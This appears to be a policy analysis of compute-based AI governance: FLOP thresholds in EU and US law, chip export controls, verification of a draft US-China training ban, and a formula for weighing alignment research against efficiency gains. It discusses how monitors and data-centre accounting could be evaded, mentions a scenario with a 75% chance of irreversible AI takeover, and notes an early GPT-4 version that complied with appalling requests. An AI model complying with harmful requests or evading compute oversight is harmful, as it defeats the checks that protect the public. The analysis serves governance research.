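The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has been backed by penalties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that from that date the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Amendments to the AI Act that entered into force six days earlier delayed the duties on high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

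California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Its heaviest duties apply only to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

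Some of these thresholds are easier to change than others. The European Commission can revise the EU threshold itself, but Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, and the legislature decides whether to make them. New York's threshold is also set by statute.

There are good reasons both to raise and to lower the European compute threshold. Ansari cites a study by Erben and colleagues that recommends raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold that once covered only a few of the most advanced models comes to cover many ordinary ones. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because a model with a given dangerous ability takes less compute to train each year. Which way to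 move it depends on whether it is meant to single out frontier models or to keep covering models with a particular capability.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical limit. FLOP is a more awkward unit for a limit because a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a more capable model each year, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion always releases the same energy.

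### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability needs C FLOP today, the threshold is T, and the compute needed falls g-fold each year. After t years the capability needs C/gᵗ. It slips under the threshold when C/gᵗ = T, which gives

t = ln(C/T) / ln g

A single discovery that cuts the requirement a further k-fold changes it to C/(k × gᵗ). The capability then reaches the threshold after (ln(C/T) − ln k) / ln g years, so the discovery brings the date forward by

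ln k / ln g

The table applies both formulas to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP. The four rates span the estimates discussed earlier.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time until 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵ | Time lost to a twofold discovery | Time lost to a fivefold discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 7.6 months | 17.6 months |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 months | 10.8 months |
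| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 3.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 2.0 months | 4.7 months |

The 16-fold row is probably the most relevant to the laws now in force. These laws attach duties to large training runs but don't ban them, so a leading company can legally train the first model with a given capability, and others can then learn from that model. At the 16-fold catch-up rate, a capability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP stays above the European threshold for about ten months. California's threshold covers only capabilities that start above 10²⁶ FLOP. A capability that first needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls below it after a year at the 3-fold rate and after about five months at the 16-fold rate.

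A single discovery matters less when the compute requirement is already falling fast, because other progress would soon have had the same effect. The time lost doesn't depend on C or T, so a twofold gain removes as many months from a high threshold as from a low one. But thresholds differ in how many months they had left. If the compute requirement for a dangerous capability was six months from falling below the threshold at the 3-fold rate, a twofold discovery puts it below immediately.

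The formula treats g as constant, which makes it too pessimistic if the largest gains shrink in smaller runs. It also assumes that everyone gets the new method. If a company keeps the method secret, its own runs can fall below the threshold while other developers still can't reach the capability.

A regulator can lower T, but only as often as the law allows. If reviews are yearly, T must start each year at or below C/g to still cover the capability at the end of the year. That is a third of the compute the capability currently requires if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or a sixteenth if it improves 16-fold. To also allow for one unexpected fivefold discovery, the regulator has to divide by five again. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, a regulator allowing for both the 16-fold rate and a fivefold surprise would set the threshold at about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

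Regulators also need to know the current value of C. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency that could lower the compute limit to compensate for better algorithms, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest how such an agency might choose the new limit. Officials would run a broad set of capability tests on new models. When a model reached a given level with less compute than any before it, they would lower the threshold in proportion. For example, if last year's best model scored 70 with 10²⁶ FLOP and a new one scores 70 with 2 × 10²⁵, the threshold would fall to a fifth of its previous value.

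This is a sensible way to use tests that are too crude to identify every danger, since they only have to show that two models are about equally capable. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But officials can react only after somebody has trained the efficient model and disclosed both its compute and its results, and a method that no declared model uses does not change the threshold.

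### Why a lower threshold covers harmless models

Lowering the threshold brings models with the dangerous capability back under the rule, along with many that don't have it, because a FLOP count doesn't measure how efficiently a developer used its compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, and a regulator lowers the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP because the best current methods can produce a dangerous model with that much. A company that trains with two-year-old methods also reaches the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, but its run achieves only what about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve with current methods, a ninth of what a dangerous model requires.

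Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft treaty would ban new training runs above that level but allow continued use of existing models, because developers have openly released many of them and stopping their use would not be feasible. Barnett, who builds on the draft, also considers existing models not catastrophically dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were both trained with compute between 10²⁴ FLOP and the European threshold. If the Commission lowered that threshold tenfold to keep up with better methods, both models would fall under duties meant for systemic risks.

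How much it matters that a threshold catches a harmless model depends on what the rule requires. A company that has to write a risk assessment loses some time and money, whereas a ban would stop the model. Under the draft treaty, even permitted runs would be laborious above 10²² FLOP, which is quite a low threshold. Anyone planning a larger run would have to hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

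Scher and colleagues reduce this harm with exemptions for things such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. But an official then has to judge what each model is for, and avoiding that judgement was much of the appeal of a FLOP count.

### Export controls: denial

A government can restrict chip exports to deny another country a particular capability or to stay ahead of it. Ansari quotes Belfield, a governance researcher, who describes the US rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", which suggests that their aim is denial. Efficiency gains undermine that aim much as they undermine a compute threshold.

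For example, the US limits chips rented abroad to about 750 H100s. If the compute needed for a capability falls 3-fold a year, those 750 chips will do next year what 2,250 do now. To hold the capability steady, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to cut the limit to 250 chips after one year and to about 80 after two. At the 16-fold rate, the limit would have to fall below 50 after one year. Limits that low would also affect companies that rent chips for ordinary AI services.

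The better an export control works, the more time each efficiency discovery saves the country it targets. If the country gets no additional chips, it can increase its effective compute only through better methods. If those methods improve threefold a year, a discovery that doubles efficiency saves it 7.6 months. If its stock of chips also grows fivefold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the same discovery saves it only ln 2 / ln 15 years, or about three months.

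### Export controls: keeping a lead

A lead holds up better, because a method that both sides use leaves the ratio between their effective compute unchanged. If one has R times as many chips as the other and both multiply their effective compute by G each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

ln R / ln G

years. The United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power by the estimate cited earlier. If physical compute grows fivefold a year on both sides and methods improve 3-fold, G is 15 and the gap is worth about 1.0 year. If methods improve 60-fold, G is 300 and the same gap is worth about 0.5 years. Rapid progress therefore shortens the lead in months even though the ratio of chips stays at 16.

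If controls limited the follower to doubling its chips each year while the leader's grew fivefold, the leader's advantage in chips would grow to 40-fold after one year and 100-fold after two. With methods improving 3-fold a year, the follower would by then be about 1.7 years behind, up from 1.0. So an effective control can lengthen a lead even when both sides benefit from every published method.

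In tests, Chinese models are about six and a half to eight months behind American ones, less than the one year calculated from a 16-fold chip gap and 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute. For that chip gap to produce a lag of only six and a half months, effective compute would have to grow about 170-fold a year, which seems too fast for developers at the frontier. Distillation is a better explanation. If it helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would, the remaining fourfold gap corresponds to a lag of ln 4 / ln 15 years, or about six months.

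That close agreement may be luck, because nobody knows the size of the gap well. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and smugglers bring some into China. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and Ansari observes that the export rules provide no way to check where a chip goes after its sale. If uncounted chips doubled China's total, the gap would be eightfold and worth about nine months before any distillation. For the same reason, one can infer little about export controls from a strong score by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, without also knowing which chips trained it and where they were.

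A lead in compute may matter more if the leading state pauses AI development. In Gan's model of two rival states, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months. With as much compute as the leader, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from secret development would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In this example, the difference in compute gives the leader seven or eight more months to detect and respond to a violation.

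Gan's figures are illustrative, and the model accounts for growth in compute during the pause but not for better methods. But a discovery that let the follower do more with its chips would presumably shorten those months too. A leader that paused its own training but kept publishing efficient methods would lose some of the benefit of its chip advantage.

### Verification: the draft agreement's limits

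Scher and colleagues proposed these limits in November 2025:

| What the limit applies to | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | 10²² FLOP | Above this, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Banned above this |
| New training runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned above this |
| Clusters of chips | 16 H100s or the equivalent | Larger clusters must be in declared facilities under monitoring |

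They call the numbers their best guesses. The agreement's technical body could change them immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. This procedure is quicker than any in the laws now in force. Even at the rate of 60-fold a year, required compute falls only about 1.4-fold in a month, so the procedure could keep up with steady progress as long as neither country vetoed the changes.

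The limit on clusters exists because inspectors can apply a FLOP limit only to chips they know about. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. Their speed per chip is two and a half times the one assumed earlier because they suppose that the developer uses numbers with fewer bits, which the chip processes faster.

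A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes 200 times as much compute as the biggest unmonitored cluster can supply in a year. At the chip speed given in the draft, it would take 3,200 H100s running for a year. The table shows how long it takes for the number of H100s needed to fall to the cluster sizes that Scher and colleagues discuss.

| H100s needed for a year-long run | How hard they think such a cluster is to find | 3-fold | 6-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
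|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 100 | Below this, it may become quite difficult | 3.2 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 16 | Challenging, and no monitoring required at this size | 4.8 years | 3.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |

Inspectors would struggle well before the point shown in the last row. At the 3-fold rate, it would take almost five years before an exempt cluster could do the job, but after little more than three years inspectors would have to reliably find clusters of about a hundred chips.

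The slower rates are more likely if a ban comes before anyone has trained the dangerous model, because a developer working in secret would have no such model to learn from. Small experiments with published methods suggest a rate of 1.5-fold a year, at which the last row would take about 13 years. If somebody has already trained the model and others can use its outputs, catch-up rates apply and the 13 years may shrink to two. So how long verification lasts depends more on when the agreement starts than on whether the limit is 16 chips or a similar number.

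Efficiency gains also make it harder to check data centres that inspectors already know about. Under the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, an operator has to show that its unexplained chip-hours could not add up to a forbidden run. At the draft's speed, a site with 100,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If a forbidden run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator can leave nearly 3% of that total unexplained. If efficiency gains cut the run to 10²⁴ FLOP, it can leave only about 0.03%. The accounts have to be ten times more exact for each tenfold gain in efficiency.

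Better instruments could help, but they may arrive late. Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimate that developing a meter inside the chip and getting it into enough chips would take 5.5 to 8 years, longer than the 4.8 years in the table at the 3-fold rate. Software that recognises training from a data centre's power use and network traffic already exists. It has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but Ansari found no systematic tests against an operator trying to deceive it.

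Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about hardware. They think that once secure monitoring has been developed, engineers could fit it to existing chips in one or two years, if governments already know where the chips are. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or operators would have to switch the chips off.

Some capability gains come from running a model for longer instead of training it more. Barnett thinks that if these gains make models dangerous, governments might have to monitor their everyday use. But he adds that if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a great deal of compute, it may be practical only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

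### Smaller clusters or less research

To remain effective as the compute requirement falls, an agreement can lower its limit on unmonitored clusters or try to slow the fall. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible revised limit. At the 3-fold rate, halving the limit in this way would offset 7.6 months of the fall, and a single discovery that halved the requirement would cancel that gain.

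To keep the same margin every year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five, then to two, and would reach a single H100 after two and a half years. At the 16-fold rate, it would reach that point in one year. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals spend on chips. A single H100 costs around $31,000, which a small company or a university department can afford.

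The burden would grow with the number of sites. Under the draft, each country would submit an updated register of its covered clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is very burdensome, since many companies already rent chips this way, but some owners will have data they are unwilling or legally unable to move. The draft also allows only 20 surprise inspections a year in any country, which would be useful if a suspicious site needed thousands of chips but would cover very few of the possible sites if any office building could contain enough.

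Slowing the fall in the compute needed for a given AI capability means restricting efficiency research. This involves far fewer people than there are computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. But around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI, so the burden depends on how broadly governments apply the restrictions.

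Scher lists 28 ways compliance could be checked, including whistleblower protection, search warrants, reviews of training code and intelligence work. He acknowledges that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. The draft treaty would also have officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures and the ban on publishing or teaching prohibited work affect what people may say and study. That makes them a more serious intrusion than counting chips, even if they reach fewer people.

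It is unclear whether such secrecy would survive a legal challenge in the United States. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether information created outside government can be classified from the moment it is created. Scher and colleagues also mention gentler precedents. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. AI researchers who could no longer work in their field might accept a similar arrangement, but companies would probably have to give up much larger profits than the biologists did.

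The draft would restrict some alignment research. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so a researcher with a new way to train honest models would need permission to try it at that scale. Smaller experiments would be exempt. The roughly 1,600 training runs in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures used about 10²¹ FLOP in total, a tenth of the threshold for a single run.

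The draft also covers restricted methods found by accident. Each country would set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries. A laboratory whose AI found a much more efficient optimiser during alignment work would report it there instead of publishing it. The laboratory could do the research while limiting the spread of the optimiser, but it would have to trust the officials who received the report.

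How much restrictions delay progress depends on how progress responds to research effort. Scher speculated that a criminal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would raise the time before a 10²⁶-FLOP capability fits on 16 chips from 4.8 years to 48. A proportional fall is unlikely, because the remaining researchers would pursue the best ideas first. If progress instead followed the square root of effort, 10% of the effort would give about 32% of the progress, and the time would rise to about 15 years. Neither calculation accounts for AI systems that replace the missing researchers.

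For a pause of two or three years at the 3-fold rate, monitoring clusters would probably be enough, and restricting research would do more harm than good. For a halt of several decades, lowering the cluster limit cannot replace research restrictions, because the limit would fall to a single chip within a few years. The choice is harder for pauses of intermediate length and at faster rates, where even a short pause might need both monitoring and research restrictions.

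### Which instrument fails first

The examples can be put in order, where each figure is the time until the instrument stops doing what its designers wanted if nobody revises it.

| Instrument and aim | 3-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, to deny a rival with a sixteenth of the chips what the leader can do now | 1.0 year | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, to cover a capability that needs 10²⁶ | 2.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
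| Limit of 16 H100s, to keep that capability out of unmonitored clusters | 4.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |

Export controls meant to deny a rival a capability are the first measure to fail, partly because the calculation assumes that the rival's stock of chips grows fivefold a year. If controls stopped that growth completely, they would take two and a half years to fail, and the threshold would fail before them. Controls meant to preserve a lead never fail in these calculations as long as one side has more chips and more compute still produces better models.

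The order also depends on each instrument's starting margin, which is 16-fold, tenfold and 200-fold. A threshold set at 10²⁴ would last twice as long as one at 10²⁵. Instruments that fail early may also be easier to repair. The Commission can lower a threshold with a legal act, though the lower threshold would cover more harmless models. But once dangerous training fits on 16 chips, a government would have to search for clusters it may have no practical way to find.

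### Rules based on capability

A rule based on what a model can do still applies when the model is trained more efficiently. European law already contains part of such a rule. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption. If an efficiency gain brings a powerful model under that number, the presumption no longer applies, but the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

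Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example. The model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses seems to come from its general skill with code, and Anthropic restricted access to vetted partners because of its capabilities. The EU AI Act recognises several sources of systemic risk that don't depend on how many FLOP the training took: offensive cyber capabilities, a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

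Capability tests could therefore replace a compute threshold in laws that require companies to assess risks, report incidents or limit access. The regulator would need tests that measure the danger well, and would need to know that the model exists, which is reasonable to expect when a company sells it openly. Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests can miss unforeseen dangers, and this objection still applies when the threshold becomes less useful.

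A ban on training is different because it aims to prevent the dangerous model from existing, and nobody can test a model before training it. Scher and colleagues say that if anyone could reliably predict capabilities, they would rather limit those than compute. The draft would allow inspectors to require tests during a run, which could catch some models partway through, but only in data centres that inspectors already monitor.

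### Rules based on the developer

A government can also regulate companies instead of models, for example every AI developer whose revenue or research budget exceeds a set amount. A better optimiser doesn't reduce a company's revenue. Such a rule would still cover the largest developers if they trained smaller models, used more compute after training or adopted an entirely new method. It could also cover AI systems that a company uses for research and never sells.

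California's law imposes its heaviest duties only on companies that have both high revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency gains allowed a large company to build its best models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it could fall outside the law even though its revenue hadn't changed. Requiring only one of the two conditions would close that gap, but it would also cover large companies that develop no dangerous AI. Legislators would therefore need a measure more closely tied to AI development than revenue is, such as spending on AI research.

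Ansari describes related proposals for cloud providers to check the identity, real owners and stated purpose of customers renting large amounts of compute, much as banks check their clients. Providers could also track each customer's total chip-hours and issue a warning when the customer approached a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The identity check would still be useful when training needs less compute, but the chip-hour limit would have to be lowered like any other threshold.

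Developer-based rules are well suited to the performance effect because they cover the companies most likely to reach a new capability first. They do little about the access effect. A small group that can use current methods to train a model as dangerous as an earlier one has no large revenue or research budget that would bring it under these rules, and if it owns its chips, no cloud company knows what it is doing. Capability tests and developer-based rules together could replace most of what the European and American thresholds do now, but not export controls or verification of a ban, which have to work against people who will not submit their models for testing.

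## Weighing a research task's alignment value against its efficiency gains

Governments may take years to adapt their rules to cheaper training, but a laboratory with a capable AI system must decide now which tasks to give it. In terms of catastrophic risk, a task is worth doing if its alignment result reduces the risk more than its efficiency gain increases it. There seems to be no published method for comparing these effects for a single task, so the formula below is a new illustration with invented inputs. It is more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for producing a number.

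### Published work on the trade-off

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the underlying difficulty the "relative progress problem". Safeguards should advance faster than dangerous capabilities, but some alignment work may advance capabilities more than safeguards. It can make existing models more useful, which brings in money for the next training run and gives developers better tools. It can also produce ideas for better model designs. Some researchers may present capability work as alignment to get funding. Warnings about how powerful AI could become may also attract more people to building it.

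Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental insights matter much, because so many people already search deliberately for better designs. Their argument is less reassuring when an alignment project involves asking an AI system for a training method that uses less compute, because the system is then searching deliberately too.

Governments and foundations have been advised to favour alignment work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. But this ratio can mislead a laboratory that has to choose between two tasks. Suppose task A cuts catastrophic risk by 1 percentage point but adds back 0.25 points through its efficiency gain, while task B cuts 0.1 points and adds back 0.01. B has the better ratio, ten to one against four to one, but A lowers the risk by 0.75 points overall and B by only 0.09.

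*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is the nearest formal treatment. It models one company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, under a regulator who limits both the service customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. The regulator has to set the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety research has no effect on capability, this ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at Gan's baseline budget. If safety research might also advance capability, the increase is up to 5.9 points in one version of the model. Finding out whether safety research advances capability would remove that increase, but finding out whether it is unproductive would not reduce it.

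Gan's result is a good reason to measure side effects early. But his model contains only one company, so an efficiency gain cannot spread to a rival or a hidden group. The side effect is partly welcome in his model, because capabilities arrive with less delay and the regulator can use the slack for more safety research. Analyzing compute control requires a model in which the gain can spread.

### A cost formula

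The cost of an efficiency gain, in percentage points of catastrophic risk, is roughly

cost = p × q × c × h × Δt

- p is the chance that strict compute control would be in force and would matter.
- q is the chance that the gain reaches other developers.
- c is the share of the advance that would not have happened anyway.
- h is the added catastrophic risk, in percentage points, for each year without control.
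- Δt is the number of years by which the gain brings the loss of control forward.

The last input comes from the earlier formula for a threshold's lifetime. If required compute falls threefold a year, a twofold efficiency gain equals 0.63 years of that decline, and a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years.

To estimate c, a laboratory can ask how soon another team would have published the same method. If that would have happened four months later, the laboratory is responsible for only about half of the 0.63 years, so c is about 0.5. With a tenfold gain, the same four-month lead would make c much lower, about 0.16, because the laboratory would still be responsible for only four months of a longer period.

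The other inputs should describe a world with strict control, because p already accounts for the chance that such a world never arrives. Progress might be slower there, with fewer people looking for the same method. If required compute fell only 1.5-fold a year, a twofold gain would be worth 1.7 years of progress instead of 0.63. A laboratory that uses today's rates may therefore underestimate the harm.

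The formula also assumes that the task produces the gain. Before the work starts, the laboratory should multiply the cost by the chance that it will. It should discount the alignment benefit in the same way:

benefit = chance of success × cut in risk if it succeeds × share that would not have happened anyway

If a project has a 10% chance of cutting catastrophic risk by 2 percentage points, and other researchers would have achieved half of that reduction anyway, its expected benefit is 0.1 percentage points.

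### Two invented cases

In the low-harm case, a task yields a twofold efficiency gain that may or may not spread, other laboratories are close to finding it themselves, and governments probably won't impose strict control. In the high-harm case, the gain is tenfold and almost certain to spread, nobody else would have published it for nearly two years, and strict control is likely.

| Input | Low-cost case | High-cost case | Ratio |
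|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| h (points a year) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Δt (years) | 0.63 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| **Cost (points)** | **about 0.06** | **about 2.7** | **about 43** |

The project with an expected benefit of 0.1 points is narrowly worth doing in the low-harm case. In the high-harm case, its harm is 27 times its benefit. To break even in that case, a project would need about a 1 in 37 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is a lot to expect from a single piece of research.

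No input in the high-harm case is extreme, and none is more than four times its value in the low-harm case. But the inputs multiply, so people who disagree moderately about several of them can reach vastly different estimates of the harm. Multiplication also means that one very low input is enough to make a gain harmless, as when the method never leaves the laboratory or everyone already has it.

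### Which beliefs drive the result

Of the inputs that differ between the two cases, p and Δt have the largest effect. The most uncertain input may be h, which is 2 points a year in both. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to about 40%. These numbers are also illustrative, but anyone who finds them plausible would choose an h far above 2.

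The MIRI researchers' position therefore doesn't require a high p. With p at only 0.1, h at 20 and the other inputs from the high-cost case, the cost is still 3.4 points. On this view, even a small chance of losing something so valuable rules out many tasks.

People who give compute control little weight can have several reasons for estimating that a discovery does little harm. Hooker's criticism of thresholds suggests a low p, because control that works badly matters little even when it is in force. Someone who expects other researchers to duplicate most discoveries soon would choose a low c. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds much smaller efficiency gains in small runs, which is a reason to expect a low Δt for small groups.

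Carlsmith's case for AI-run alignment research rests mostly on the other side of the comparison, the large benefit he expects from the research. His doubts about a long pause suggest a modest p, and the importance he gives to restraint suggests a high h. The formula shows how large the benefit has to be, but it can't establish whether he is right to expect that much.

A laboratory can learn something about q, c and Δt by searching the literature, testing the method at several sizes and asking how many people will know about it. It can't do much to improve its estimates of p and h, which depend on future politics and on how dangerous advanced AI turns out to be, so it should do the calculation with several values of each. The decision is easy if the task looks worthwhile under all of them or bad under all of them.

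### What the formula leaves out

Cheaper AI has benefits that a calculation about catastrophic risk ignores, such as faster medical research and lower prices. Barnett accepts in his study of algorithmic innovation that restricting such innovation would delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks, though he thinks some loss of speed is probably worth it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the spread of capabilities may also strengthen defences against misuse and leave less power with a few companies. A laboratory that gives weight to these benefits would treat a task's efficiency gains as somewhat less harmful.

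The formula also leaves out racing. If q is zero, the formula gives a harm of zero, but the laboratory that found the gain can still use it to build a stronger model sooner, and its rivals may hurry to keep up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI advances twice as fast, systems at each level of capability have only half as long to do safety research before stronger ones replace them. Keeping the gain secret does not prevent this loss of research time and may make it worse.

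The total harm from many tasks is harder to estimate than the harm from one. Ten tasks like the low-harm case would do about 0.6 points of harm if their gains were independent. But some gains overlap, as Patel and Han found when they combined better data with better training recipes, so the total might be smaller. Similar AI systems at different companies may also find the same methods at the same time, which would lower c for all of them. But if a laboratory has set p too low, it has underestimated the harm from every task, and running many small tasks would not correct that error.

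The harm may not rise steadily with time either. If governments are six months from completing a treaty, losing those six months could prevent the agreement, while losing six months a decade earlier might do little harm. Harms and benefits also affect each other. An alignment method that other developers adopt makes a year without compute control less dangerous, which reduces h. But it doesn't reduce the danger from developers who ignore it, and compute control is most needed for those developers.

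### Sorting tasks by whether the gain can be avoided

A laboratory avoids much of the downside if it can get the alignment result without producing the efficiency gain. How often it can do so depends on the kind of research.

Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, are the easiest case. A test for deception, for example, runs on a finished model and doesn't change how models are trained. Tests of AI research ability are an exception, because a developer could train agents on them and then use the agents to look for efficiency gains. Keeping the tasks private while publishing the scores would prevent most of that. Good evaluations may even help compute control, since officials need capability tests to know how far to lower a compute threshold.

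Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained network, for example to detect deception. It too can usually produce its alignment result without making training cheaper, but understanding networks better can suggest better designs. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on letting models handle longer texts, in which Poli and others said the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. The interpretability researchers could not easily have withheld that gain, because someone else invented the method later. *should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* concludes that whether to publish depends on how readily a result advances alignment compared with capabilities. Most interpretability results seem unlikely to lead to a large efficiency gain, but the laboratory may not recognise the exceptions.

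Oversight methods, such as weak-to-strong supervision, are harder to separate from capability research because better supervision also gives a model a better training signal. The AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 transparency plan* mentions them as research whose alignment value regulators would have to weigh against its effect on capability. "Debate", a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge, began as a safety proposal, but Guest and colleagues note that it also improved accuracy at classifying images. A laboratory can avoid some of the capability gain by using an oversight method only to check a finished model's work, but it would then lose the chance to correct the model's behaviour through training, which may be most of the method's value.

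A laboratory can study what behaviour to reward in reinforcement learning separately from how the model learns from the reward. In its early work on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI first used human feedback to make the model as helpful as possible, and a tester found that this version would try to satisfy even appalling requests. A further round of training made the model less harmful by using the same general technique with feedback that rewarded different behaviour.

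A laboratory studying which rewards produce honesty can use an ordinary learning algorithm and the extra compute it requires. It would have little to withhold, because the resulting examples of honest behaviour are of little use for training a model in mathematics. But if the experiment concerns the learning algorithm itself, the alignment result may also be the efficiency gain, because a method that teaches honesty from a tenth of the usual attempts may teach programming just as quickly.

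Optimiser and architecture search usually has the weakest claim to be alignment research. Its alignment value comes mostly from making other experiments cheaper or from teaching an AI system skills it can use elsewhere. The laboratory can normally get the same alignment results by buying more compute instead, and experiments as small as Anthropic's on the ten alignment failures need little compute.

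Some architectures have alignment value of their own. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a design that is easier to interpret and also learns from less data. A laboratory can't separate these two properties, so it has to accept the efficiency gain or give up the design. A safer design might instead need ten times as much compute. That design would pose no threat to compute control, and the AI Futures Project argues that good regulation would encourage companies to agree to use it.

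The laboratory should also test how large a training run must be before an architecture's advantage appears. A design that saves compute only in runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would barely help anyone with the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, though it could still speed up the largest companies.

### Doing low-gain tasks first

A laboratory with more tasks than it can run at once could begin with those unlikely to make training more efficient. It would get some of the alignment benefit while compute control was still intact, and might find that it did not need the other tasks. Postponing those tasks can also reduce the harm they do. In the high-harm case, the laboratory is about 1.9 years ahead of everyone else. If it postpones a task by a year and others keep to their schedule, its lead falls to about 0.9 years and the harm falls from 2.7 points to 1.3.

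However, early alignment work may be worth more than late work. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with no extra safety research. Adding safety research at a steady share of compute reduces it to 58%, while doing more of it early reduces it to 51% at the same cost to customers. Early work helps more because the knowledge it produces lowers the risk from then on. If a laboratory's most valuable task also has a large efficiency gain, postponing it could do more harm than good. It makes more sense to rank tasks by net benefit, including the loss from waiting, and to start with the task with the smaller efficiency gain only when two are otherwise close.

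IFP proposes something similar for the whole industry. Governments and experts would identify which kinds of AI-run research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds in advance. If research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and researchers to safety work, defences against misuse, or selling and applying existing models. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines on how many resources should go to alignment and which directions in capability research are less risky. It does not think today's level of automation justifies the shift.

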